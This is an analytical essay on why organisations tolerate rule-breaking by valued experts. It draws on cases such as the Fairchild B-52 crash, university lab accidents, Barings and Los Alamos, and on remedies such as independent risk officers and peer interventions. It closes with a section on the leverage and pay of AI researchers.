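*Darker Shades of Blue* (Kern, 1995) reconstructs the three years before the accident from 49 testimonies to the Air Force's investigation board and 11 interviews by Kern. He wrote the study to teach officers about leadership, and he admits that his anger sometimes shows.

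The B-52's technical manual limited how steeply a pilot could bank and climb. Other regulations set minimum altitudes, prohibited flying over a crowd and required approval from higher command for air-show displays. Holland headed the section that evaluated the other pilots at Fairchild, so he was responsible for ensuring that pilots there knew these standards and for enforcing them. Kern describes seven occasions on which Holland broke them.

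| Occasion | What Holland did | What commanders did |
|---|---|---|
| Air show, May 1991 | Exceeded bank and climb limits and flew over the crowd | No known action |
| Squadron ceremony, July 1991 | Made passes that a witness put as low as 100–200 feet | Possibly a spoken reprimand |
| Air show, May 1992 | Climbed at an estimated 60 degrees or more | The new head of flight operations privately threatened to ground him for good |
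| Pacific bombing mission, April 1993 | Flew in a prohibited close formation and let a crew member film live bombs from the bomb bay | No known action |
| Air show, August 1993 | Climbed at what one crew member estimated as 80 degrees | No known action |
| Yakima bombing range, March 1994 | Flew far below the 500-foot minimum, once at under 30 feet | A spoken reprimand |
| Rehearsal, 17 June 1994 | Exceeded limits that the wing commander had just set | No known action |

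Four wing commanders, three heads of flight operations and five squadron commanders served at Fairchild during this period, according to Battema (2012), in *Accountability*. Several of them watched the displays in person.

The Yakima flight came closest to ending Holland's career. His copilot, Captain Eric Jones, testified that he had to grab the controls to get the bomber over a ridge. Jones thought they cleared it by about 15 feet, and he said Holland laughed. The crew told their superiors that they would never fly with Holland again. Their squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, asked the head of flight operations, Colonel William Pellerin, to ground him.

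Pellerin heard Holland's side, reprimanded him orally and let him go on flying. He didn't watch the video of the flight, ask his predecessors about Holland or tell the wing commander. McGeehan then decided that his crews would fly with Holland only if McGeehan himself was on board, and he was in the copilot's seat when the bomber crashed.

Pellerin later pleaded guilty to two counts of dereliction of duty, admitting that he had not sought approval for the display and had not looked far enough into complaints about Holland. A third count, for failing to ground Holland, was dropped as part of the plea bargain (The Spokesman-Review's *Officer Pleads Guilty In Fairchild B-52 Crash* (1995)), so no court ruled on the charge closest to selective non-enforcement. The military judge reprimanded Pellerin, fined him $7,500 and told him, "You treated him as a special case" (The Spokesman-Review's *Air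 Force Reprimands, Fines Colonel* (1995)). Prosecutors charged none of the wing commanders, one of whom testified in exchange for immunity.

Pellerin clearly knew and could have acted, but he went no further than a private reprimand. The others' cases are a little less certain. Brigadier General James Richards, the wing commander in 1993, testified that he had never seen Holland act unprofessionally, although he had watched that year's display. Kern points out the contradiction but leaves open whether Richards didn't know the rules or had been misinformed.

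There is also some evidence from Fairchild on how less valued staff were treated in comparison. In Roswell, New Mexico, a commander grounded a newly qualified aircraft commander for copying a steep, low turn he had seen Holland perform at an air show. This shows how another leader treated a junior pilot, but not what Fairchild's leaders would have done. A better comparison involves Colonel Weinman, who led a temporary bomber wing on Guam in 1990. Kern heard him warn the pilots there that the next one to break an altitude limit would have to explain why he shouldn't be grounded and sent home. A year later, as Fairchild's wing commander, Weinman watched Holland's first display and took no known action. However, his warning on Guam was to a group and was not a punishment, and he may never have had to carry it out.

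Holland's commanders depended on him for knowledge of the rules. In 1993 Richards relied on Pellerin to tell him what an air-show display could include, and Pellerin relied on Holland. Unlike the missing files in Crozier's factory, the regulations at Fairchild were available, yet Pellerin told the court that he hadn't known the display needed approval. The risk that Holland would leave and hurt the organisation doesn't explain their leniency very well, because colleagues said that he was close to retirement, his squadron was about to close, and no rival employer flew B-52s.

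Idiosyncrasy credit seems to explain more, since Holland had over 5,200 flying hours and had passed all 31 of his flight tests. Such credit should run out, but Holland's never did, perhaps because of turnover among his commanders. None of them recorded a reprimand or told his successor about one, so each new commander treated Holland's next breach as a first offence.

One captain copied Holland's steep climb at a show in Canada and slowed to about 70 knots, which is too slow for a B-52 to fly. A pilot said he and others had stopped complaining because the wing's leaders had watched the 1991 display and given Holland "a license to steal".

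### Two university laboratories

On 29 December 2008 a fire in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) burned Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, over 43% of her body. She died 18 days later. She had been working with a chemical that ignites in air, and she was not wearing protective clothing. Patrick Harran, a professor of organic chemistry, ran the laboratory.

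Two months before the fire, UCLA inspectors found people working in the lab without lab coats. California's workplace safety regulator cited the university for not correcting the problems the inspectors found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. University officials called the fire a tragic accident and described Sangji as an experienced chemist who had been trained in the procedure, but the regulator's criminal investigation report concluded that she was neither experienced nor well trained (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

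The inspection shows that UCLA's safety staff knew about the missing lab coats, but it doesn't show whether anyone who could have disciplined Harran also knew. The university's defence of the laboratory after the fire doesn't prove that it was protecting a valued professor, because an employer that expects a prosecution has its own reasons to deny fault.

Prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies under the state's labour code. These were thought to be the first such charges in the United States over an accident in an academic laboratory. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison, but he accepted a deal that postponed the prosecution while he did 800 hours of community service, taught chemistry to school students in the summers and paid $10,000 (Fox News, 2015). He admitted no wrongdoing. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that prosecutors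 dropped the case against the board after it agreed to fund a $500,000 scholarship and introduce new safety measures.

A judge later ended Harran's agreement nine months early, against the district attorney's wishes (Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*). This is weak evidence of favouritism towards a powerful scientist, because the judge found that he had met all the terms, and neither judge nor prosecutor needed anything from him. We can learn little from the settlement about how UCLA itself treated him, and because of it there was no trial to examine what the university had known.

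The second accident, at Texas Tech University, has a much fuller public record. On 7 January 2010 a graduate student there lost three fingers in a chemistry laboratory explosion, which also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. He and a younger student had made about 10 grams of an explosive compound. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth. None of the students interviewed by accident investigators understood it to be a strict limit.

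Two earlier incidents in the same research groups could have served as a warning. In one, a student who had confused units reported making 30 grams of an explosive. The principal investigator knew about the danger and immediately divided the explosive into smaller amounts. Nobody told anyone outside the groups, so the department could truthfully say it was unaware of the danger.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* found that the university had safety rules for toxic chemicals but very few for explosive ones. No policy required the students to ask before they increased the quantity of the compound they were making, so the explosion itself is a poor example of non-enforcement.

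The board found that inspectors often reported violations in the department's 118 laboratories to both the principal investigator and the department chair, but that often nobody corrected them. The safety office had no power to close a laboratory, and it reported to the vice-president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over professors. Some principal investigators thought that inspectors who notified the chair were "building a case" against them. The board described the department as a set of "fiefdoms", in which professors were officially subordinate to the chair but did more or less as they liked. The chair also ran a research group, and so had a conflict of interest.

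Texas Tech's chair knew of violations and often left them uncorrected, although it is less clear how much the chair could have done alone. There is no sign that professors with large grants were treated better than those with small ones. If all of them could ignore the inspectors, the department was closer to Gouldner's mock bureaucracy. However, the board might have missed favouritism because it is not an enforcement agency and deliberately looks for the organisational causes of individual decisions.

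After the accident, the university moved the safety office under the vice-president for research, who controls internal research money. The Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the project without setting safety conditions for work with explosives, added some. Both changes gave enforcement to someone with more power over the professors.

### Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, hired the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini as a visiting professor in late 2010. The neighbouring Karolinska University Hospital employed him as a senior physician (Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini Case*). He replaced the damaged windpipes of three patients there with plastic ones treated with stem cells. By the time an investigator found him guilty of scientific misconduct in 2015, two of the patients had died and the third had spent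 almost three years in intensive care.

At Karolinska Institutet, the leaders themselves broke rules to recruit and keep a star, Macchiarini. An external inquiry led by Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, found that the institute had improperly pushed through his recruitment in 2010 and his contract extension in 2013 (Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case* (2016)). A separate investigation for the hospital found that the institute had pressured the hospital to hire him, according to The Local's *Report details Karolinska errors in Macchiarini case* (2016).

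The institute received warnings about Macchiarini's competence and scientific rigour but did not take them seriously enough (Science|Business, *Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case*, 2016). Four doctors who had helped to care for the patients complained that his papers described the patients as healthier than they were. These complaints prompted the misconduct investigation, according to *Inquiry Finds Misconduct by a Top Surgeon, Paolo Macchiarini*. The institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, nevertheless cleared him in August 2015. The board commissioned Heckscher's inquiry only in February 2016, after a Swedish television documentary about the transplants (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, 2016). Hamsten resigned that month.

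The institute's leaders extended Macchiarini's contract when they could have let it expire. They had heard the warnings, but it is less clear whether they knew of a breach, because they may have honestly disbelieved the complaints. That would be a different mistake from believing them and doing nothing. The leaders also had a personal reason for disbelief, since a serious look at Macchiarini would probably have exposed how they had hired him. This is an inference, but it suggests that leaders who stake their own reputations on a star can come to depend on the star's reputation.

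A less famous surgeon might not have fared any worse. According to Patmalnieks in *Heckscher*, a report on the institute's own news site, the inquiry criticised the institute in general for "an attitude of nonchalance towards the regulations". Its leaders may also have been careless about other appointments that nobody had reason to examine.

### Barings and JPMorgan

Banks normally keep the people who trade apart from the people who settle and record the trades, so that a trader can't hide a loss. At Barings, a London merchant bank, Nick Leeson controlled both functions in the Singapore office. He hid growing losses from unauthorised trading, and those losses brought down the bank in 1995. Managers, auditors and regulators did not detect the trading for more than two years (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors*, 1995).

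An internal audit in 1994 identified Leeson's double role, but managers ignored the warning, according to Pirani's *Case Study*. Pirani sells risk-management software, so its summary is not strong evidence of what each manager read. The outside auditor, by contrast, called the Singapore controls satisfactory. The British government told Parliament that this was hard to reconcile with the lack of separate duties there (Hansard, 1995).

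Barings had an obvious reason not to upset Leeson. At times his office appeared to produce as much as 20% of the bank's published profits, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors Australia. But he was using his control of the records to hide losses, so those figures made him look far more valuable than he was. Leaders deciding how much to tolerate from an employee should check who produces the evidence of that employee's value.

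Barings could have corrected the problem without punishing anyone, by putting somebody else in charge of settlement. An honest trader would have had little reason to resign over that. Managers could have known about and ended the trader's dual role in trading and settlement, but they didn't know about the hidden trades. There is no evidence of how they would have treated a less profitable trader with the same two jobs.

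In 2012, traders in the London office of JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, lost about $6bn on complex bets. The office broke the bank's risk limits 330 times in the first four months of that year, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, which drew on a US Senate investigation. That is nearly three breaches a day, although a single large position can break several limits at once and keep breaking them until someone reduces it.

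In this case, JPMorgan detected the breaches and even sent its regulator reports that showed them. The regulator's officials later said they had been paying more attention to parts of the bank they considered riskier. JPMorgan then changed how it measured risk, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was among those who approved the change.

Revising a risk model so that a breach disappears while the position stays the same looks like what Bozçağa and Holland call dilution, although banks also have legitimate reasons to revise their models. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that staff had targeted the models, and described a culture in which "risk limit breaches were routinely disregarded" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, 2013).

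JPMorgan fits the first three conditions about as well as Fairchild does, since the limits were the bank's own and its managers could have ordered the traders to cut their positions. But "routinely disregarded" suggests mock bureaucracy. If breaches were routine throughout the bank, nobody needed to make an exception for a star trader, and the number of breaches doesn't show who got away with them.

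### The director who stopped all work

A leader who reads these cases might decide to deal harshly with the experts, as G. Peter Nanos did in 2004 when he was director of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

Los Alamos carries out nuclear weapons research, and its staff must account for every disk that holds classified data. The government had doubts about how the University of California ran the laboratory, and in 2003 it decided to let other organisations compete for the contract. On 7 July 2004 two classified disks appeared to be missing. Nanos, the laboratory's director, blamed a few employees who flouted the rules, and about a week later he stopped all work except critical missions and essential functions (Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004)). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that he first consulted senior officials from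 the university and from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory.

The Energy Department concluded in January 2005 that the disks had never existed, but it still called the laboratory's cultural weaknesses "severe" and cut the university's management fee for the year. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the cut was $5.1m and left about a third of the original $8.7m. AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) gave $5.8m, which is more likely to be right because it would leave exactly a third.

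The stoppage lasted until February 2005, although many people returned to normal duties after a month. The laboratory estimated the cost at $119m, while the National Nuclear Security Administration's estimate went as high as $367m, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). The government refused to pay $14m of the costs but accepted most of the spending as reasonable.

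The laboratory's teams identified more than 3,400 security and safety issues during the stoppage, GAO reported. That is about $35,000 per issue on the laboratory's own cost estimate and about $108,000 on the higher one. It is unclear from the count how many of these issues were serious, or how many an ordinary inspection would have found.

Four people were dismissed, one was forced to resign and seven were formally reprimanded, according to a news article quoted in *Los Alamos Missing Disks Never Existed*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot. Many scientists resented the accusations made by the director, Nanos, and some attacked him on an employee's public blog. He left in May 2005, ten months after he had stopped the work. The anger may have hastened his departure, but the laboratory he ran had also just lost most of its fee.

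Los Alamos mostly shows the harm that bad enforcement can do. Nanos shut down nearly the whole laboratory before anyone had established what had happened to the disks, and most of the staff affected had nothing to do with them. He could have closed the group that kept the disks and checked its inventory first, which would probably have revealed the bookkeeping error at a small fraction of the cost.

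The large sums also don't measure what a leader risks by disciplining a star, which is losing someone the organisation can't replace. They came from months of disrupted work at Los Alamos. Punishing only one or two people, on good evidence, might have cost very little and would probably have had more support. Emerson argued that a leader's authority over one member depends on the support of the others, and Nanos gave all his staff the same grievance.

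His defenders could reply that he didn't know in July that the disks didn't exist. If someone had stolen nuclear weapons data, a week's delay could have done far more harm than a needless stoppage. That justifies a fast and broad response at the start. It is a weaker justification for publicly blaming staff before the investigation was over, or for continuing the stoppage for months after mid-August reports that the disks had never existed.

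### Disasters are a biased sample

Apart from Los Alamos, we know about these cases because something went badly wrong. Inquiries can therefore show what share of disasters followed leniency, but not how often leniency leads to disaster.

Suppose that the heads of 100 out of 1,000 laboratories each spare a valued rule-breaker. Two of those 100 laboratories have a serious accident, as do nine of the other 900, so in this invented example leniency doubles the risk from 1% to 2%. Nobody writes a report about the 98 lenient laboratories that had no serious accident, so people who read the reports on the other two will see that leniency led to a serious accident both times. The heads of the 98 conclude that leniency is safe, because they kept a valuable person and nothing happened.

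Nobody can replace the invented numbers with real ones for university laboratories. The Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 incidents since 2001, but there was no national system for reporting accidents or near misses. Even less is known about breaches that did no harm.

Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Once people know that a bomber crashed, each of the pilot's earlier stunts looks like a warning, and witnesses may remember being more worried than they were. A nurse at Fairchild testified that after a planning meeting she had said she hoped Holland would crash at the rehearsal and not at the show, so that she would have fewer bodies to pick up. She may well have said it, but she recalled it after four people had died. People's actions before the crash are better evidence than their later memories of what they said. Jones's crew refused to fly with Holland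 three months before the crash, and McGeehan asked for him to be grounded. Both had something to lose by complaining about a senior officer, and neither could have known that he would crash.

The same evidence makes it harder to excuse Pellerin by saying that the danger is obvious only in retrospect. Yet leniency at Fairchild could easily have done no visible harm. Most of the squadron's crews had already left for other bases, and Holland was expected to retire soon. If he had flown a slightly wider turn on 24 June, his record would probably still show 31 flight tests passed and no reprimands.

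## What happens when enforcement is taken out of the dependent leader's hands

After the explosion at Texas Tech, the university put its safety office under a vice-president who controlled research money. If leaders spare valued staff because they depend on them, a change like this should affect how the next rule-breaker is treated. The theory also predicts that leaders will be more willing to use sanctions too mild to drive anyone away. Remedies can therefore help test the theory, although the researchers who evaluated them were mostly studying other questions and didn't record how valuable each offender was.

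The decision has to move to someone who does not depend on the offender. If the whole university relies on the chemistry professor's grants, that person has to come from outside the university.

### Risk officers in banks

Traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually make a little money and occasionally lose a great deal, and their managers share the rewards in good years. Many banks therefore have a separate department, under a chief risk officer, that measures and limits risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether American banking groups with stronger risk departments had fewer extreme losses.

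Their index covers 72 listed groups between 1994 and 2009. It combines six facts about each group in each year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
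- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They weighted the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination that captures the most variation between groups. The weights therefore come from the data rather than the researchers' opinions.

The main measure of losses, tail risk, is the average fall in a group's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk in the following year was 5.4% lower in a comparison across groups, and 13.2% lower in a comparison of each group with itself over time. The larger reduction would take tail risk from its sample average of 4.7% to about 4.1%. Groups with stronger risk departments in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

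A cautious bank might appoint a strong risk officer and also take fewer risks, without the first causing the second. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much other groups of similar size had strengthened their risk departments after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. This predicted a group's own index in later years, and the predicted part of the index was still associated with lower tail risk. The result gives some support for a causal effect, but groups of similar size may have changed in other ways at the same time, and Ellul and Yerramilli accept that they can't fully separate the explanations.

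The index may also measure a risk officer's seniority better than his independence. None of the six facts shows whether he could stop a trade or whom he reported to. Share prices can't show who broke a limit or what happened to them afterwards. A good risk officer might reduce losses by telling the bank about dangers it had missed, in which case dependence on traders didn't cause those losses.

Traders can defeat a risk department by changing their positions faster than its staff can follow, or by getting the measurements changed, as happened at JPMorgan. Banks may also appoint risk managers to satisfy their supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks. Ellul and Yerramilli treated this possibility as the main rival to their own hypothesis. Every group in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 fewer than half of those officers were among the five best-paid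 executives.

The groups that had done worst in 1998 had weaker risk departments over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other groups did. This gives little reason to expect organisations to fix the problem themselves, since the leaders who most need an independent check may be the least willing to create one.

### From a cup of coffee to a disciplinary hearing

Hospitals can threaten a doctor's right to practise there, but they are wary of doing so. According to a 2013 opinion article on KevinMD, they might lose a high performer, and the chief who would have to act often knows the doctor personally. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville developed two programmes that begin with a much less drastic step, one using reports from co-workers and the other using complaints from patients.

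Webb, Dmochowski and colleagues (2016), in *Using Coworker Observations to Promote Accountability for Disrespectful and Unsafe Behaviors*, describe the co-worker programme. It covered 1,352 physicians and 674 other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners. A risk manager reads each report within two hours and refers anything unlawful or egregious to the officials who investigate such cases. The rest go through these steps:

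| Step | What sets it off | What happens | People who reached it by the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal talk | A first or second report | A trained colleague passes on the report in private | 190 |
| Awareness | A third report within three years | The department chair or a delegate shows the physician how he compares with his peers | 34 |
| Guided intervention | Further reports | Someone in authority sets a written plan, which may include a medical evaluation | 2 |
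| Discipline | Failure to change | Formal action by the hospital | 0 |

Webb and colleagues illustrate the first step with a surgeon who refused to follow a new infection rule that required him to change his gown and gloves partway through an operation. He told his team the change wasn't necessary. The colleague who spoke to him conceded that the evidence varied from one part of the rule to another, called him a key contributor and a model for others, and asked him to reconsider. This praise is close to what Emerson meant by giving status.

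By the end of 2014, seventeen physicians had completed a year since their awareness meeting. Twelve had no new reports, two had one, and three had two or more. This result is consistent with the meetings having a large effect or a very small one, because physicians enter this group after an unusually bad run, which is partly luck. If each of the seventeen attracted an average of one report every two years, about ten would have a year without reports by chance, even if nobody had spoken to them. If the average were one report a year, about six would.

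The patient-complaint programme has more data and the same difficulty. Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues followed it at Sanford Health, a largely rural American hospital system with more than 1,400 physicians. Over six annual rounds, 124 physicians with high complaint scores had awareness meetings. Sixty per cent substantially reduced their scores, 33% did not improve, and 7% left. In an earlier study of 373 high-risk physicians at 16 medical centres, 64% improved their scores by at least 15%, 19% stayed the same, and 17% got worse, according to *Study: Peer Interventions Reduce Patient Complaints of Physicians* in Becker's ASC Review.

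People chosen for their high scores tend to score lower later, even without intervention. A randomised trial could account for this by delaying the meeting by a year for half of the physicians, but these evaluations had no such comparison. Vanderbilt Health reports that the cost of malpractice claims per high-risk clinician fell by 83% in one group after the programme began, but describes the link as "not necessarily causal". *Interventional strategies for the management of the disruptive physician*, a systematic review, found only seven studies of remedies, most of them small and descriptive.

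The departures at Sanford are more informative about dependence. Pichert and colleagues consider 7% similar to ordinary turnover, so few doctors seem to leave a hospital because a colleague has talked to them quietly. In the earlier cost comparison, a sanction that people will accept was one of the changes that made enforcement worthwhile, and hospitals use these talks in large numbers.

They seem much slower to go beyond awareness meetings. About 41 of the 124 Sanford physicians had not improved, but only five were in a guided intervention. Some of the others may not have been due for one, since the programme allows two or three awareness meetings first. Still, department chairs and a senior dean decide on the later steps at Vanderbilt, so the decision returns to people who may need the offender just as sanctions become more damaging to impose.

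Colleagues can also stop the process earlier. Vanderbilt calculates the complaint scores for other hospitals, so the physician's own department doesn't do the counting. But at Sanford, the local committee's chairs and the colleague who would deliver the message must first agree that the data are compelling. In the first five months that Vanderbilt tracked delivery of co-worker reports, colleagues did not pass on 11 of 70. They judged some reports inconsistent, petty or vague, which may have been a fair judgement or a favour to a friend. The report stays on the central database, so withholding it as a favour protects the physician less.

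Fear does not stop every witness from reporting, either. In *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, a study of 35,120 physicians, 9.1% had at least one report from a co-worker, and surgeons were the most likely to have one.

### Badges that record hand-washing

Electronic monitoring removes the need for a witness. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 American hospitals who wore badges that recorded when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, staff used the dispensers 28.4 times a day per bed before tracking began and 46 times at launch, an increase of 62%. Workers without badges showed no change.

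Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above where it had started. The researchers estimated that at this pace the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

Some units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser use. Staats and colleagues found that compliance in these units fell below its level before the monitoring. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 uses a day before the study to 28.4 afterwards. It also gives 28.4 for a different quantity, so one of the two figures may be an error, but the drop itself is not in doubt.

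Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested in *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* (Becker's Hospital Review) that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so neither remained once the badges were removed. She added that the team had no data on the caregivers' psychology. It is also possible that units dropped the badges because their managers had already lost interest in hand hygiene.

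The initial gain is some evidence against dependence as a general explanation for broken rules. The badges changed what managers could see but didn't make them less dependent on the staff. Much of the earlier non-compliance must therefore have come from something else, such as inattention or tiredness. In other research by the same team, staff cleaned their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of a twelve-hour shift and 35% at the end.

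A surgeon who dislikes the badge can leave it in a locker, or press the dispenser without cleaning their hands. More importantly, a manager still has to look at the data and act on it. Infection Control Today (2021) describes a surgical department where electronic devices tracked the hand hygiene of 19 physicians and 53 nurses. Compliance was 58% while managers held regular meetings about it, 46% at a later follow-up, and 34% at another during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals, but the first drop suggests that measurement does little without a manager's attention.

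### Making the breach impossible

If an organisation can prevent a breach physically, it never has to punish anyone for it. The chemistry department could fit a laboratory door that opens at night only when two people present their cards. At Texas Tech, a storeroom could have issued only enough material to make 100 milligrams of the explosive.

Such a control also lets the leader decide at a better time, because he chooses the lock before anyone has broken the rule and before he faces a particular person's resignation. Refusing a professor an override is less of an insult than suspending her.

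But someone always has the power to override the control. A professor locked out of her laboratory at midnight will ask for a master key, and a department head who couldn't have disciplined her may not be able to refuse. Or her students will prop the door open. The control still has some value, because a request for a key leaves a record and an inspector can easily see a propped door.

The evidence is limited. Accident cases can show where a lock would have helped, but not how often organisations with good locks give valued staff a way around them. A fair test would compare who receives overrides and why. Locks also suit only some rules. They can enforce a limit on the number of people in a room, but not a requirement that an experiment be safe.

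### Penalties fixed in advance

A penalty fixed in advance is meant to solve the commitment problem. The results so far conflict. In Bellizzi and Hasty's experiment, sales managers still treated top salespeople more leniently even when company policy prescribed the punishment.

At Vanderbilt, leaders agreed in advance that three reports in three years would lead to an awareness meeting. Thirty-seven physicians reached that number. All but two had the meeting, and those two were already facing stronger measures, so no one appears to have been exempted. This is probably partly because the step was mild, and a manager has little reason to spare a star a conversation. Vanderbilt has no comparable record for dismissal because no case reached that stage.

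Hospitals usually keep more discretion in serious cases. Under Stanford Health Care's policy, leaders "generally" address persistent concerns at the second level or above, and can skip levels if an incident is egregious enough. This flexibility is sensible because serious cases differ, but a leader who wants to protect someone can cite the word "generally" to justify an exception.

Even when a penalty is fully automatic, the leader can still be lenient by deciding that the incident wasn't a breach or by making up for the penalty afterwards. A hockey coach, for example, can give a penalised player more ice time.

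### Making leaders personally liable

Personal liability leaves the decision with the dependent leader but changes what he stands to lose. Leaders were prosecuted after the UCLA fire and the Fairchild crash, both of which were fatal, but two cases are too few to show whether personal liability makes other leaders stricter.

Liability that depends on an accident is a weak incentive when accidents are rare. In the earlier example, punishing the star lowered the probability of an accident by one in a thousand. A leader who would personally lose $10m after an accident would therefore gain only $10,000, on average, from punishing her. People don't weigh the prospect of prison this way, and fear of it may influence a leader more than the calculation implies. Making leaders liable whenever they know of a serious breach and do nothing, even if no one is hurt, would give them a stronger reason to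 act.

A law that punishes only knowing tolerance would also give the head a reason not to find out, for instance by telling the porter to stop sending notes. Pellerin's conviction partly avoided this problem, because one of the charges he admitted was failing to look far enough into complaints.

### What stricter enforcement can damage

These remedies all depend on people continuing to report what they see. If a report can end a career, people who like the offender will stop reporting, and the offender will hide more carefully. This may be the best argument for Vanderbilt's gentle first step. Co-worker reports there rose after the conversations began, which suggests that staff had not been frightened off. In two cases, physicians did retaliate against people who had reported them, and the hospital treats retaliation as an egregious offence. Webb and colleagues also worry that staff might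 report each other when they could have just talked.

Stricter enforcement can also reduce cooperation, as it did at Gouldner's plant, and the hospitals that switched off their badges may have ended up with less willing staff than they began with.

A system that treats everyone alike can still be unfair. Vanderbilt forwards most first reports to the physician without investigating them, which keeps the process quick but means that some physicians hear about complaints they don't deserve. A surgeon who works with thirty people also has more potential critics than a pathologist who works with three, so the same trigger may be stricter for the surgeon. And the surgeon who kept his gloves on may have been right about the evidence, so someone still has to review the rule even if enforcement makes him comply.

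Overseers can also come to depend on the people they oversee. The health physicists at Eastern University needed researchers' goodwill to do their work. A risk officer whose bonus rises with the bank's profits has much the same interest in a trader's success as the trader's manager does. Outside monitors need to keep clients such as Sanford, which signed a contract of several years with Vanderbilt's centre. Many of those who evaluated Sanford's programme worked for Sanford or the centre, which is another reason to want an independent trial. Rotating overseers, or having a regulator pay them, would reduce their dependence, but a newcomer knows less about the work and is easier to mislead.

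### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies address different causes, so one that fails in a particular organisation may simply be the wrong one for it.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk officer | A manager who personally gains from the offender or depends on him | The whole organisation's dependence on the offender |
| Graduated peer intervention | Sanctions so costly that leaders avoid them, and offenders who don't realise how they compare | Offenders who know and don't care |
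| Electronic monitoring | Breaches that nobody sees or dares to report | Leaders who see a breach and do nothing |
| Technical prevention | The need to punish a valued person at all | Overrides, and rules that no device can enforce |
| Penalties fixed in advance | Threats that leaders drop when the time comes | Discretion over what counts as a breach |
| Personal liability | Leaders who bear little of the harm themselves | Leaders who avoid finding out |

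None of these makes the offender easier to replace. If the whole organisation depends on her, it needs either an outside enforcer, such as a regulator that can withdraw its licence, or a way to depend on her less. In the earlier cost comparison, a trained deputy was enough to make the company enforce its rule. But training a deputy can take years, and the offender may be the only person who could do it.

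## How much leverage AI researchers have over their employers

An AI company might struggle to find someone it could train as a deputy for its best researcher. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. For China, a headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says about 200 people can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Both numbers are guesses, and headhunters earn more when talent seems scarce. But few companies can afford a very large training run, so few people can have led one.

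Some AI researchers know what Chinese researchers call the "recipe", which includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data and which tricks work. Much of this knowledge comes from failed experiments and is hard to write down. When one of these researchers moves to a competitor, the old employer loses more than that person's own work, because the competitor gains their knowledge of the recipe. However, each move also makes the recipe less scarce, because another company then knows it. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) argues that the highest pay goes to people in whichever position is currently the bottleneck, and that it will move elsewhere when the bottleneck does.

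Most employees of AI companies don't have this kind of power. Fortune (2026) reports that some applicants to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired. A company with applicants that keen can fill most of its posts. AI companies probably depend, in Emerson's sense, on only a small share of their researchers.

### What the pay figures establish

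Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, contains some of the firmest figures. It valued all outstanding share options at $98.2bn on 30 June, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Nobody had received this accounting value in cash. An April offer to buy shares paid about $4.66bn to selected shareholders, including current and former employees. Neither figure shows how much any individual researcher received.

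Estimates of individual fortunes vary widely. Shortly before the shares were listed in November, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported an estimate by Hill, a firm that tracks private companies' shares, that about 50 early employees could end up with $100m or more. After the listing, Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* put Hill's figure at about 600. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives at least 400 and an average of more than $40m per employee. Hill assumed in both estimates that the company was worth about $1.5tn, so a higher share price doesn't explain why the second is twelve times the first.

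OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5m per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Wilkins in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. The average covers about 4,000 people in all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show what researchers earned.

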